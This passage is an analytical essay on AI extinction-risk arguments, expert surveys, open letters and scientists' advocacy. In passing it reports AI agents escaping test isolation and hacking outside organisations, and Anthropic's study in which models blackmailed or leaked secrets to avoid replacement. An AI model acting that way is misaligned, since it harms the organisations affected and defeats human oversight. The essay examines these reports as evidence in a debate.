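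All of these points count against a guarantee of control, but most of them show less than they seem to. A weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win, so people can sometimes foresee a result without foreseeing the steps. Rice ruled out a single method that works for all programs, but engineers still prove that particular programs behave correctly, with methods like those of Joseph Sifakis. The puzzle shows that nothing can obey every conceivable order, which is also true of people we usually trust, such as bus drivers. Yampolskiy may still be right in practice, since nobody has produced a comparable proof of correct behavior for a very large neural network.

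It is a long way from there to almost certain extinction. Nobody can guarantee that a given bridge will stand, and most bridges do. Yampolskiy's answer is that a superintelligence would have to be safe for ever, without "a single slip up", so that even a small risk eventually catches up with everyone. If the risk is r each year, the chance of disaster within n years is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

A constant risk of 1 percent a year gives a 63 percent chance of extinction over a century. For the chance to reach 99.9 percent in a hundred years, the annual risk has to be about 6.7 percent. If the annual risk starts at 1 percent but falls by a tenth every year as people learn, the total never reaches 10 percent, no matter how many years pass. Perfect safety is impossible in all three cases, but the totals differ because of how large the annual risk is and whether it falls, and impossibility proofs don't establish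 either.

Each slip would also have to be fatal. The agents that broke into Hugging Face got past their controls, but nobody died. Yampolskiy would say that people can't recover from the mistakes of something vastly more intelligent than they are. But he told Hagens that, once control is gone, it is a matter of time before the machine "decides to do something with us". He also said that nobody knows how to predict the future states of a greater mind. If that's so, nobody can be 99.9 percent sure that it would decide to kill everyone. He would have to argue separately for a further premise about the machine's goals, for instance that almost any goal would lead a superintelligence to remove people as obstacles.

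His advice never to build superintelligence doesn't depend on the risk being as high as 99.9 percent. He told Hagens that narrow systems, each trained for one job such as folding proteins, could supply all the economic and scientific benefits. If he is right, the world would lose little by forgoing superintelligence, and a far smaller risk of extinction would be enough to justify doing so.

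## Surveys and joint statements: what agreement among researchers shows

Few computer scientists share Roman Yampolskiy's near-certainty that AI will cause human extinction, and some of the most distinguished think the danger is remote or imaginary. People who can't judge the arguments themselves may hope to settle the question by counting the experts on each side. The value of a count from a survey or open letter depends on what the experts thought they were agreeing to and how many of them formed their views independently.

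### What the sceptics argue

Yann LeCun objects mainly to the third step of the argument, on gaining resources and resisting shutdown. He says animals want to survive and dominate one another because evolution favoured those that did, whereas a machine will have such drives only if its designers put them in. When he made this case on Facebook in 2019, Stuart Russell answered that a robot told to fetch coffee already has a reason to stop people switching it off, since it can't fetch the coffee once it's off. LeCun replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence wouldn't be stupid enough to give it such a goal without safeguards.

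That reply moves the dispute to the second step, whether engineers can reliably set a machine's goals. LeCun accepts that a badly designed machine might resist its owners, but he trusts engineers to design a good one. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, he also blames the recent break-ins by AI agents on engineering failures rather than existential risk. He is right about the engineering failures, since the companies had isolated their tests badly. But his optimism depends on engineers getting the safeguards right, and Karadeglija (2026), in *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made*, reports that models from Anthropic, Meta and Google have also hacked outside organisations. LeCun can answer that engineers learn from failures, as they did with aircraft. Constantin quotes Geoffrey Hinton's reply that "if it takes over,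 you don't get a second chance".

Andrew Ng once compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He made a more useful argument in December 2023, when he described an experiment in his newsletter *The Batch*. He gave GPT-4 a pretend function for starting a nuclear war, told it to cut carbon emissions, and added that people were the main cause of those emissions. The model never called the function, however he worded the request, and chose milder options such as a publicity campaign. Ng concluded that an AI was extremely unlikely to wipe people out by accident while pursuing a harmless goal.

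Ng's experiment is a fair answer to the crudest version of the paper-clip story, in which the machine has no idea that anyone would object. But in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic put 16 leading models to work in a fictional company, and models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. The researchers designed the scenario so that only harmful options would work, whereas Ng's model had plenty of harmless ones. Neither test shows how a much more capable system would behave, but Anthropic's shows that Ng's result doesn't hold for all current models in all situations.

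Before her complaint about misleading metaphors, Melanie Mitchell made a related argument in a 2019 article for the *New York Times*. She criticised Russell's example of a machine that solves climate change by getting rid of people. Human intelligence, she wrote, is closely tied to emotions, desires and a sense of self, so she doubted that anyone could build a machine with superhuman intelligence but without these. Those who warn usually reply that a machine could know what people want without wanting it too, just as a con man understands his victims' wishes very well. The agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to support this reply, since Malo Bourgon says they understood that nobody had intended their solution. Mitchell would probably question the word "understood". Her objection is strongest against the idea of a machine that is brilliant at everything except understanding its instructions,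 but few of those who warn now base their arguments on such a machine.

Moshe Vardi of Rice University has spent nearly 50 years on machine reasoning and on proving that computer systems work correctly. Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, introduces him in *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives* as having an h-index above 100 and over 65,000 citations. Vardi told Shapira that people would have to be "incredible idiots" to let the technology get so far out of control that it wiped them out. He couldn't rule it out, but called it "very unlikely".

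Vardi also objected to the question about his p(doom), because there are many dooms. He prefers to ask whether humanity will still be here in a thousand years. If the economy keeps growing at 2.1 percent a year, it will be about a billion times its present size by then (1.021 to the power of 1,000), and he doesn't think the earth could sustain so much spending. His fear about AI itself is that people will lose their work and the purpose they find in it. His confidence that AI won't cause extinction rests on a belief that people won't be idiots. LeCun relies on much the same belief, and neither man's technical work gives him special authority on it.

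Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* includes a September 2026 objection from Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute. She says that scientific claims must be falsifiable and that predictions of extinction are not. An undated forecast can't be falsified, but some of the steps behind it can be tested. For example, engineers can test whether models resist shutdown or escape an isolated computing environment.

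Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in both computer science and microbiology, doubts that an AI could make a virus that kills everyone. He compares the task to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole model collapse. He says that if it were easy, designing drugs would be easy too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a superintelligence could trick a person into doing the laboratory work, and Nate Soares replies that it could use an automated laboratory. Larsen and Soares thus explain who or what would carry out the steps, but not how the AI would get them right without many failed attempts. Xing is one of the few people in the debate with credentials in both relevant sciences, and his point deserves weight. But it covers only one route to extinction, and the work might be easier for a machine that outperformed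 all biologists.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Sceptics and alarmed scientists both include Turing Award winners, so a wider sample would help. AI Impacts, a research group with ties to the AI safety community, has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, for which the group wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest round, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

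The main question asked respondents how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

| | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | About 20,000 | 19,874 |
| Response rate | 15 percent | 10 percent |
| Respondents | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median answer to the main question | 5 percent | 10 percent |
| Mean answer | 16.2 percent | 18.3 percent |
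| Year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |

The group received 2,052 responses in the later round but excluded those from people it had invited by mistake. The answers were 21 months old when the group published them. They predate the Hugging Face break-in and most of the models people now use, so they can't show how researchers reacted to either.

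The median doubled between the two rounds, but the mean rose by only about two points, which suggests a smaller rise in alarm. People asked for a probability tend to pick round numbers such as 1, 5 or 10, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a few of them change their answers.

Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents in the December 2024 round gave 1 percent or less and another quarter gave 25 percent or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, so a layperson has no consensus to defer to. He is right that nobody should treat 10 percent as an established scientific finding. But most respondents don't regard the risk as negligible. About three-quarters put it at 1 percent or higher, the level that Senator Kennedy thought deserved serious attention.

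Respondents also disagreed about what to do. When asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose faster, 29 percent the current pace and 34 percent slower. Since 51 percent gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of 10 percent or more, at least one in seven must have held that view without choosing a slower pace, unless very different groups answered the two questions. Support for more AI safety research was broader, at 72 percent.

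Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a newer poll, from October 2026, in which nearly 40 percent of researchers wanted to slow the most advanced systems. The news site Cybernews polled only 103 people, so even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error of 9 or 10 points. Opinion may therefore not have changed since 2024.

### Who answers, and what they think the question means

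About 760 people in the December 2024 survey, or 4 percent of those invited, gave a probability of at least 10 percent. The true share of researchers who are that worried could be as low as 4 percent, if everyone who didn't answer would have given a lower figure, or as high as 96 percent, if they would all have given 10 percent or more. The numbers alone can't narrow that range, so the survey's value depends on whether the people who answered resemble those who didn't.

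A self-selected audience can give very different results. At a public event on existential risk at Harvard, organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average answer of 50.5 percent before the event began, three times the researchers' mean in 2023. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of interviews with current and former staff of AI companies that has the same weakness. The non-profit Palisade Research found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety staff are overrepresented.

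In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the head of the surveys argues that her sample is much better than that. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", not risk. Respondents received about $50 each, which gave unconcerned researchers a reason to take part, and 95 percent of those who began the survey reached its final page. Women responded less often than men and gave less extreme answers, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. People who had studied in Asia also responded less often, and they were more worried than average, so their lower response rate led the survey to understate researchers' concern.

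Her best evidence comes from asking people how much they had thought about smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about them little or very little gave a median of 5 percent, the same as everyone else, so a rush of worried specialists can't have produced the 2023 result. But this also means that the median reflects a general impression in the field more than it reflects expertise. Severin Field's survey supports this conclusion, since it found that most machine-learning researchers didn't know the main terms of AI safety.

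Expert surveys may also include too many people who are optimistic about their field's potential, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes. That optimism would lead to earlier predicted dates for powerful AI, but its effect on respondents' fears is uncertain.

The wording is a bigger problem than the sampling. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5 percent among those asked about AI advances in general and 10 percent among those asked only about people's "inability to control future advanced AI systems". The second risk is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. Describing how the disaster would happen apparently made it easier to imagine, and so made it seem more probable.

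The randomly assigned versions of the question also led to a misunderstanding. Mitchell pointed out in 2023 that a famous statistic from the 2022 survey, that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction, came from only 162 people. AI Impacts answers that the other respondents received similar questions and gave similar answers. This defends the sample well, but the median for the other versions was 5 percent, so Mitchell was right to object to how people used the number.

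Forecasts about timing show an even larger effect. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2098. That is 56 years later, even though an occupation is largely a collection of tasks.

Researchers may also interpret the phrase "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in different ways. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the probability is for literal extinction, but suspects the share is low. Reporting that researchers see a 10 percent chance of human extinction therefore overstates the result.

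Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects more broadly that putting the question this way promotes the idea it is supposed to measure. AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents first answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation. The answer format may also matter. In another study, which AI Impacts discusses, people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts doubts that researchers who write 5 percent mean a tiny fraction of 1 percent, and notes that nobody seems to have repeated the result. The study is still a reason not to read much into the difference between 5 and 10 percent.

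In a 2025 survey of over 4,000 AI researchers, O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open-ended question about what concerned the researchers most. Portfolio reports that only 3 percent named existential risk. The survey's response rate was 4 percent. Its result is compatible with the earlier finding, because a researcher can think there is a real chance of an AI catastrophe and still worry more about other things.

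The definition of "catastrophe" can change a headline as much as the number does. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports what 272 specialists in AI and its governance thought about 24 kinds of risk. They answered anonymously over three rounds and saw one another's reasoning between rounds. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they judged 18 of the 24 more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But losses of over 100 billion dollars counted as a catastrophe, a threshold Hurricane Katrina passed in 2005.

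### Specialists and skilled forecasters

Researchers know how AI works, but they may not be especially good at forecasting. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI specialists put the risk of extinction about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. IDM gives only the specialists' figure, not the superforecasters' lower one.

Nobody can yet say which group is right about extinction, but the institute has checked their shorter-term forecasts. In 2025 it looked at four measures of AI progress, three of which were standard tests of language models and mathematics. On average, the specialists had given the results that occurred a probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. The fourth measure was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July of that year, which specialists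 had given a probability of 8.6 percent and superforecasters 2.3 percent.

The specialists were closer, although both groups greatly underestimated the pace of progress. This supports the specialists' judgement on the first of the four steps, how quickly AI becomes capable. It is little evidence for their judgement on the other three, since someone who expected rapid progress and harmless machines would have scored just as well. Across all the tournament's subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found no clear link between a person's accuracy on short-range questions and their estimate of existential risk.

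The institute has also had trouble with wording. Its continuing panel of experts, LEAP, described several possible futures for AI and asked members what share of the panel would eventually say that each one came closest to the truth. The average answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23 percent. According to a comment under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this figure as the probability of the scenario itself, rather than a prediction of the panel's future opinions, and corrected its report after a critic noticed.

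### What a signature commits someone to

A survey at least lets respondents give their own estimates, whereas people asked to sign an open letter can only accept or refuse the whole text.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published the first of the well-known letters, which called on laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk signed it, and over 30,000 other people eventually did too. The first list of signatories included some false signatures, including one in LeCun's name. The letter mentioned propaganda, lost jobs, machines that might replace people, and loss of control over civilisation, so a person might have signed because of any one of these.

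Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to the first hundred signatories to ask why they had signed. Their paper, *Why They're Worried* (2023), reports that relatively few respondents feared that AI would soon threaten humanity. Many were mainly worried about how fast the companies were racing one another, and many didn't expect the pause to happen. The newspapers that described these signatories as believing in an apocalypse had misread them.

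The Center for AI Safety avoided much of this confusion in May 2023 by publishing a 22-word statement that explicitly mentions extinction. Hinton, who hadn't signed the pause letter, signed the statement, as did Bengio, Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It says reducing the risk should be a global priority but doesn't give a probability or propose a remedy.

Vardi also signed the 2023 statement, although he calls extinction very unlikely. These positions are consistent, because even a small chance of extinction can justify a good deal of research. For example, a 1 in 10,000 chance, multiplied by 8.2 billion people, gives 820,000 expected deaths. A signature shows that the signatory takes the risk seriously, not that they expect the disaster, so it is a mistake to list Vardi among the doomers because he signed.

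Later statements asked for more, and some famous signatories of the earlier ones did not sign them. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which three AI policy and safety groups organised for the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. Over 200 people signed, including ten Nobel laureates. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* notes that the call didn't specify the red lines, and that senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it but their chief executives did not. Jackson (2025) suggests in *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* that the chief executives did not sign because the call, unlike the two statements of 2023, sought binding rules.

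A month later the Future of Life Institute went further with its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and eventually over 100,000 others. The celebrities and politicians added no technical evidence, but they showed that the idea had support well outside AI research. The surveys suggest that broad scientific agreement on safety is still far off.

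In September 2026 Hinton and Bengio published a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and others. Co-authoring a paper normally means more than signing a letter, because co-authors are supposed to have contributed to the work and to answer for all of it. Each therefore had a chance to remove claims they couldn't defend. Pachocki and Clark also work for competing companies, which makes a shared text somewhat stronger evidence of agreement.

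The latest letter is the most technical. On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for stricter containment of AI models that are capable of hacking. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* puts the number at 463 and sets out their three requests:

1. Organisations should at first keep such models on computers with no connection to outside networks (air gapping).
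2. An international body should set standards for safer ways of connecting them.
3. Organisations should report every escape to that body, which would eventually publish the reports.

David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, said that models breaking out of their tests had directly prompted the letter, according to *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026). Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, along with Nicolas Papernot, who helps lead the research programme at Canada's AI safety institute.

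The scientists who signed the letter warned of far more damaging attacks on critical infrastructure, which is a much smaller claim than extinction. Someone could believe that AI will never threaten humanity and still want it kept off the internet during tests. LeCun, who didn't sign, calls the incidents engineering failures, and the signatories mostly ask for better engineering. The 400 signatures are good evidence that the companies' containment is inadequate, because many of the signatories are qualified to judge that, but they are hardly any evidence about human extinction.

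### Copies and independent judgements

Goldman's point about agreement can be put into numbers. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that advanced AI is seriously dangerous, which is the same as odds of 1 to 9. An expert then warns her that it is. She thinks this expert is twice as likely to give the warning if the danger is real as if it isn't, so she should double the odds, to 2 to 9. For three experts, the rule is

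new odds = old odds × r₁ × r₂ × r₃

where each r is the strength of one expert's warning, given what the earlier ones have said. If all three reached their views independently and each is worth a factor of 2, the odds go up by 2 × 2 × 2, or 8. They are now 8 to 9, a probability of about 47 percent. If the second and third experts merely repeat the first, their factors are 1 and the odds only double. The probability is then 2 in 11, or about 18 percent.

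Real experts are usually only partly independent. If the second expert checks the first one's argument against her own research, her agreement might multiply the odds by 1.5. If the third checks it less thoroughly, the factor might be 1.2. Combined with the first expert's factor of 2, these multiply the odds by 3.6 and raise the reader's probability to about 29 percent. Bengio read Russell before agreeing with him and relied on Hinton for part of his case, so the three men's signatures are stronger evidence than one signature but much weaker evidence than three independent ones.

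Experts who don't copy one another can still hold dependent opinions if they rely on the same evidence. Hinton and Bengio both changed their minds after seeing the same few language models. If those models gave a false impression of how close human-level AI was, both men would have been misled.

Repeat signatures add even less evidence. The same three men signed the extinction statement, the superintelligence statement and the containment letter. A reader who sees Hinton's name on a third list learns only that he still holds an opinion he has often given to the press. She learns more from a new signer, especially one whose own work gave him a separate way to check the claim. Papernot studies how attackers defeat machine-learning systems, so his support for air gapping adds evidence about containment beyond Hinton's.

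Surveys avoid some of this repetition, because respondents answer alone and usually can't see what others have said. But their answers still aren't independent. Most of the 760 researchers who gave at least 10 percent have read the same news and used the same products. Counting each of their answers as doubling the odds would multiply the odds by an implausible 229-digit number. Answers from the less worried half would also have to lower the odds.

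In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The models' answers came out at about 10 percent, the same as the median of the latest human survey. This shouldn't be counted as confirmation from 241 more experts because, as the researchers say, the models' judgements aren't independent. Developers train their models on much the same text, which includes years of articles about what Hinton, Bengio and the surveys have said.

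Agreement among sceptics should be discounted in the same way. When LeCun, Ng and Vardi each say that engineers will build in safeguards, or that people won't be foolish enough to let AI run wild, readers should ask whether each has checked this for himself. If all three are relying on the general good sense of their profession, their statements amount to a single argument.

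## Researcher, adviser or campaigner: academic standing and public advocacy

A scientist who signs a call to ban superintelligence tells the public what she believes and asks governments to act on it. Many scientists think that asking for action will lead people to see her as a campaigner and discount what she reports about the evidence. Others reply that anyone who expects a disaster should not keep quiet. Most of the scientists who warn about AI combine research with campaigning and also take on roles between the two.

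### Pielke's four roles

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke describes four roles a scientist can play in public life. A pure scientist publishes what she finds and takes no interest in how people use it. A science arbiter answers factual questions from the people who have to decide. An issue advocate uses her expertise to argue for one course of action. An honest broker sets out the options and their consequences and leaves the choice to others.

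Pielke illustrates the roles with a visitor who asks where to eat in an unfamiliar town. The pure scientist tells him about nutrition, and the science arbiter answers any question he asks, such as which restaurants serve fish. The issue advocate sends him to her favourite restaurant. The honest broker gives him a guide to all the restaurants in town.

Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students were acting as pure scientists when they published their image-recognition network in 2012. Publishing research can also be a form of advocacy, as when Roman Yampolskiy publishes his impossibility proofs partly to persuade people that nobody should build superintelligence. Someone who chairs a review of the evidence for governments is a science arbiter, or an honest broker if the review also compares policies.

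A scientist can take on more than one role in the same testimony. When Yoshua Bengio testified before the Senate in July 2023, he was an arbiter when he explained what AI systems could do and an issue advocate when he urged Congress to regulate them. Anyone who signs a call for a ban is also an issue advocate.

Hinton's first warnings don't fit any of the four roles. The New Statesman's *The men who made the future* (2023) describes a talk in Cambridge where he told the audience that he had "decided to shout fire" but didn't know what to do about it "or which way to run". No government had asked him a question, and he wasn't recommending a policy. An alarm like this limits people's choices slightly, because it makes doing nothing harder to defend, but it leaves the other options open.

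Pielke doesn't think advocacy is wrong. He contrasts two kinds of dispute. When a tornado may be heading for a building, everyone inside wants to survive, so a reliable report of its path settles what they should do. People who disagree about abortion have different values, so no fact will settle their dispute. Scientists can simply supply facts in the first case, but in the second somebody has to argue for a choice or set out the options.

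Human extinction looks like the tornado in Pielke's scheme, since almost everyone wants to avoid it. But researchers disagree about whether AI will cause it. Safety measures would also delay medical progress, and people who agreed on the probability of extinction could still disagree about how many years of delay to accept. Pielke's scheme therefore has a place for advocates in the debate over AI.

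He objects to hidden advocacy, which he calls stealth issue advocacy. A scientist who says science requires a ban on superintelligence is doing this, because how much risk to accept is a political choice.

### Bengio's two jobs

Bengio is hard to classify because he is openly both an arbiter and an advocate. The International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, makes no policy recommendations. But he has signed calls for a pause, for red lines, for a ban on superintelligence and for stricter containment, and he leads his own laboratory, LawZero. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026) reports that he announced the containment letter himself on X. In 2024 he publicly supported a California bill on AI safety, which the governor vetoed.

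There are good arguments for letting one person research, advise and campaign. Someone who has spent years reading the evidence will probably form a view about what to do, and a rule against stating it would produce chairs who hide their views or have none. Readers who know Bengio's opinions can watch for bias. The governments that chose him in November 2023 also knew his opinions, because he had already signed both of that year's famous letters.

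Bengio also doesn't write the report alone. Nearly a hundred experts worked on the first full edition. Its senior advisers included Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also Arvind Narayanan, who thinks governments should ignore estimates of extinction risk. Bengio's best-known views are about loss of control, and the 2025 edition said that experts disagreed greatly on that question, with some finding it implausible and others thinking it likely. He would probably have left this out if he had wanted to use the report for his campaign.

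The main argument against a campaigner chairing the report is that readers can check its sentences for accuracy but have to trust the chair's decisions about which topics to cover and which experts to invite. A government that dislikes the findings can also point to the petitions and say that a campaigner wrote the report. And if a newspaper introduces Bengio as the report's chair in an article about a petition, readers may think that the report supports the petition.

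Climate science has had a similar dispute over advocacy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) aims to inform policy without prescribing it, but critics accused some of its leaders of publicly promoting particular policies. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, set up by national science academies, reviewed the panel's procedures. It warned that straying into advocacy could only damage the panel's credibility, and asked for guidelines on how its leaders should speak in public.

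The sociologist Robert Merton had a more practical idea of impartiality than people usually demand of a chair. Navaie lists Merton's four norms of science, which include disinterestedness and organised scepticism. Merton's disinterestedness didn't depend on scientists having pure motives, because he thought the institutions of science kept all sorts of motives in check, mainly by having other experts examine the results. By that standard, Bengio's impartiality depends on whether people who disagree with him have enough power over the text.

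The advisers are some protection, but they can only advise. A co-chair who doubts the danger would be better protection, because neither chair could leave out a topic without the other noticing. Bengio could then keep signing letters, and a sceptical minister would have more reason to read the report.

### Does advocacy cost scientists their credibility?

Many scientists believe that they should stay out of politics altogether. Their usual argument runs:

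1. When a scientist advocates a policy, the public trusts her less.
2. If she abstains, she keeps that trust.
3. The trust is worth more than anything her advocacy could achieve.

So scientists should abstain from advocacy.

Several researchers have tested the opening premise by experiment. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a short biography of an invented climate scientist and one of six of his Facebook posts, chosen at random. In the mildest post he reported a scientific finding. In others he discussed risks or policy options, or called for action in general terms. In two he called for a specific policy, either limiting carbon dioxide from power plants or building more nuclear plants.

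Participants found the scientist highly credible in five of the six versions of the post. He lost credibility only when he called for nuclear power plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group was about the same whichever version people had seen.

People marked the climate scientist down when he supported nuclear power but not when he asked for carbon limits, which suggests that advocacy itself wasn't the problem. Perhaps they disliked nuclear power, or didn't expect a climate scientist to support it. But with about 206 people per version, a comparison of two versions would usually miss a loss smaller than roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The experiment also tested a single post by a stranger, so it can't show what happens when a famous scientist campaigns for years.

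Taking sides between politicians seems more damaging. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. The following summer, Floyd Jiuyun Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans for an experiment that he reported in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023). Half of them read about the endorsement, and the rest read about the journal's new visual design. Reading about the endorsement greatly reduced Donald Trump supporters' trust in *Nature* and somewhat reduced their trust in scientists in general.

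Zhang then offered participants articles about COVID-19 vaccines, including some from *Nature*. Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement were more than a third less likely to ask for the journal's articles. Biden supporters trusted *Nature* slightly more after reading about it, but the effect was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. The endorsement hardly changed anyone's opinion of the candidates. *Nature*'s editors replied in 2023 that they would still endorse candidates when the occasion demanded.

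Individual scientists who post about politics also lose credibility. In *Politicized Scientists* (2024), Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg analysed the Twitter posts of 98,000 academics and then showed invented profiles of scientists to about 3,700 Americans and 135 journalists. Politically neutral scientists seemed the most credible. The more strongly a profile leaned to the left or the right, the less the Americans believed the scientist's research or wanted to read it.

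These results support a narrower premise than the argument's. People forgive a scientist who asks for a policy that follows from her subject, at least if they don't dislike the policy, but they are less forgiving when she takes a political side.

Advocacy can also make a researcher's warnings less informative, even to a perfectly fair audience, and experiments on trust don't measure this effect. Suppose a researcher with no public position would issue a warning 60 percent of the time if a danger is real and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. Her warning should triple a listener's odds that the danger is real (0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3). Once she leads a campaign, she might issue the same warning 95 percent of the time if the danger is real and 80 percent of the time if it isn't. It should then raise the odds by only about a fifth (0.95 ÷ 0.8 is about 1.2). A listener who still thinks she is honest would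 learn less from her warning, because she was likely to issue it whether or not the danger was real.

Some loss of credibility is therefore deserved. A campaigner can limit it by showing her evidence, since a listener who can inspect the logs of an AI system escaping from a test doesn't need to take her word for it.

It is also doubtful that scientists keep the public's trust by staying silent. Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025) and found that trust averaged 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Eighty-three percent of respondents said that scientists should communicate with the public, and 49 percent said they should actively advocate specific policies. While 78 percent thought scientists competent, only 42 percent thought they listen to other people's views, and silence is unlikely to improve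 that figure. However, these answers reflect what people say scientists should do, and someone who approves of advocacy in principle may still distrust an advocate she disagrees with.

### From climate change to AI

None of these studies was about AI, and the results may not all carry over. When Kotcher and colleagues did their experiment, Americans had known for years which party worried more about the climate, so one more post could hardly change how they saw the issue. Opinions on AI have been less closely tied to party, so computer scientists can more easily ask for policies without appearing to take sides. They could also do more harm, because people might learn from a few prominent partisan remarks which side they are supposed to be on.

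Climate scientists also have a broad consensus behind them, so people can see one who asks for lower emissions as speaking for the field. Computer scientists disagree about superintelligence, and one who asks for a ban on it is taking a side. His colleagues will contradict him in public, and listeners may reasonably take his advocacy as a sign that he has gone further than the evidence.

The result about nuclear power is probably the most useful one for AI. The requests in the containment letter of October 2026, such as keeping dangerous models off the internet during tests, resemble the carbon limits because they follow from the signatories' own work and require little of the public. Stopping all training of large models would deprive people of products they use, so a demand for that would be more like the nuclear plants. Zhang's result should carry over most directly, because his participants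 were reacting to a scientific institution that took sides on Trump, and that reaction doesn't depend much on the science involved.

### Costs inside the university

A scientist can also lose the respect of colleagues. The Sagan effect, named after the astronomer Carl Sagan, is the belief that researchers who become famous with the public are worse at research, or at least that other researchers think they are. Harvard refused Sagan tenure in 1968, and in 1992 members of the US National Academy of Sciences voted against admitting him. The academy gave him its Public Welfare Medal two years later.

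The Harvard decision is weak evidence for the effect, since Sagan's television series *Cosmos* didn't appear until 1980. The academy's vote is better evidence, because by then he was the best-known scientist in America. Fame hadn't kept him from doing research, even if his colleagues thought it had. The writer Michael Shermer calculated that Sagan published about one scientific paper a month, on average, from 1957 until his death in 1996.

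In *Scientists who engage with society perform better academically* (2008), Pablo Jensen and colleagues studied several thousand researchers at France's national research centre, the CNRS. Those who gave public talks, worked with industry or taught were also more active academically than those who didn't, and this work had almost no effect on their promotion. This counts against the idea that only second-rate scientists talk to the public. It doesn't prove that public work doesn't harm a scientist's career, because energetic people may do more of everything, and journalists prefer to call researchers who have already published a lot.

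Many scientists still expect some disapproval. When the Royal Society surveyed 1,485 British researchers in 2006, 20 percent agreed that colleagues think less of scientists who engage with the public, while 64 percent said the need to spend time on research kept them from engaging more.

All of this evidence concerns popularising science, which annoys fewer people than campaigning to close down part of one's own field. There seems to be no comparable study of AI researchers who campaign, so nobody knows how often hiring committees or grant panels have penalised applicants for giving warnings. Severin Field's survey suggests that the penalty may be mild, since most of his respondents wanted AI researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks. However, colleagues who share that concern may still dislike the publicity.

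The risk also depends on rank. Hinton is an emeritus professor who has won major scientific prizes, so academic committees have little power over his career. The University of Toronto featured his warnings in *The Godfather in Conversation*, where he says "I'm just sounding the alarm." He had also left Google before he spoke out, and he said in an interview collected in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* that it is easier to voice concerns "if you leave the company first".

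Tenured professors such as Russell and Yampolskiy can't easily lose their jobs, but they still need grants, students and favourable reviews. A doctoral student or a researcher on a two-year contract has no such protection. One lukewarm letter from a supervisor can end her career, and she may never find out why.

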